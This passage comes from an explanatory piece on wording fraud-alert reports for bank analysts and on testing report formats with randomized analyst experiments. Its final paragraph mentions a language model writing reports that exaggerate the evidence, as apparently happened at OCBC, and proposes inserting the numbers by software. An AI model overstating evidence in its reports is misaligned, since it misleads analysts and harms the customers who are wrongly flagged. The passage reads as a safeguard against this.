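Analysts may stop reading text that looks the same every time, and this is a bigger risk than the time the report takes to read. At 250 words a minute, an analyst can read the full report in about 35 seconds, which is short compared with a half-hour review. "This result may contain errors" is true of every report, so it doesn't help an analyst judge a particular one. Directive 203 warns against boilerplate when analysts explain how a judgement has changed, and the same advice applies to caveats. The bank should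 cut any caveat that would be the same for every customer.

It also helps to put the uncertainty in the claim itself. If a report begins with "possible fraud" and adds a caveat below, a colleague can copy the claim without the caveat. That can't happen with "29 in 1,000 customers with this link are fraudsters", because the claim includes the uncertainty. Someone could still rewrite it as "linked to known fraudster", so the bank's software should insert the whole line automatically when an analyst forwards a case.

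### Testing a format before use

The experiments on likelihood ratios, hedges and confidence scores mostly involved people who weren't fraud analysts, so a developer can't assume that the one-line report will work. A test could go as follows:

1. Collect closed cases with known outcomes, and keep fraud about as rare as it is among real alerts. If half of the test cases were frauds, a format that made analysts suspicious of everyone would do well.
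2. Assign analysts to formats at random, including the format the bank uses now.
3. Ask each analyst for the probability of fraud before and after reading the report, and what they would do next. The two probabilities give an effective likelihood ratio to compare with the correct one, and they reveal whether the evidence backfired.
4. Vary the evidence. Some reports should have a ratio of 3 and others a ratio of 300, and some should contain two links from the same source. Analysts who answer "about 3%" every time have memorised a number and aren't reading the reports.
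5. Ask each analyst to summarise the case for a colleague, then ask the colleague for the probability. This measures how much of the uncertainty survives being passed on.
6. Set the pass mark in advance, and include the worst errors in it, because a good median answer can hide a minority who commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

The last step needs more people than most banks have. A developer would need about 370 analysts per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious misreadings from 17% to 10%, but only about 40 per format to detect a fall from 50% to 20%. A small bank can therefore identify a very bad format, but would have to pool its results with other banks to choose between two decent ones. Giving each analyst more cases would help only a little, because someone who misunderstands the format once will probably misunderstand it again.

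If a language model writes the reports, the developer also has to test them for exaggerations like those at OCBC. A simple safeguard is to have ordinary software insert every number from the original calculation and let the model write only the surrounding words. The developer should still check those words, because the model could put the correct 2.9% next to "strong indications of fraud".
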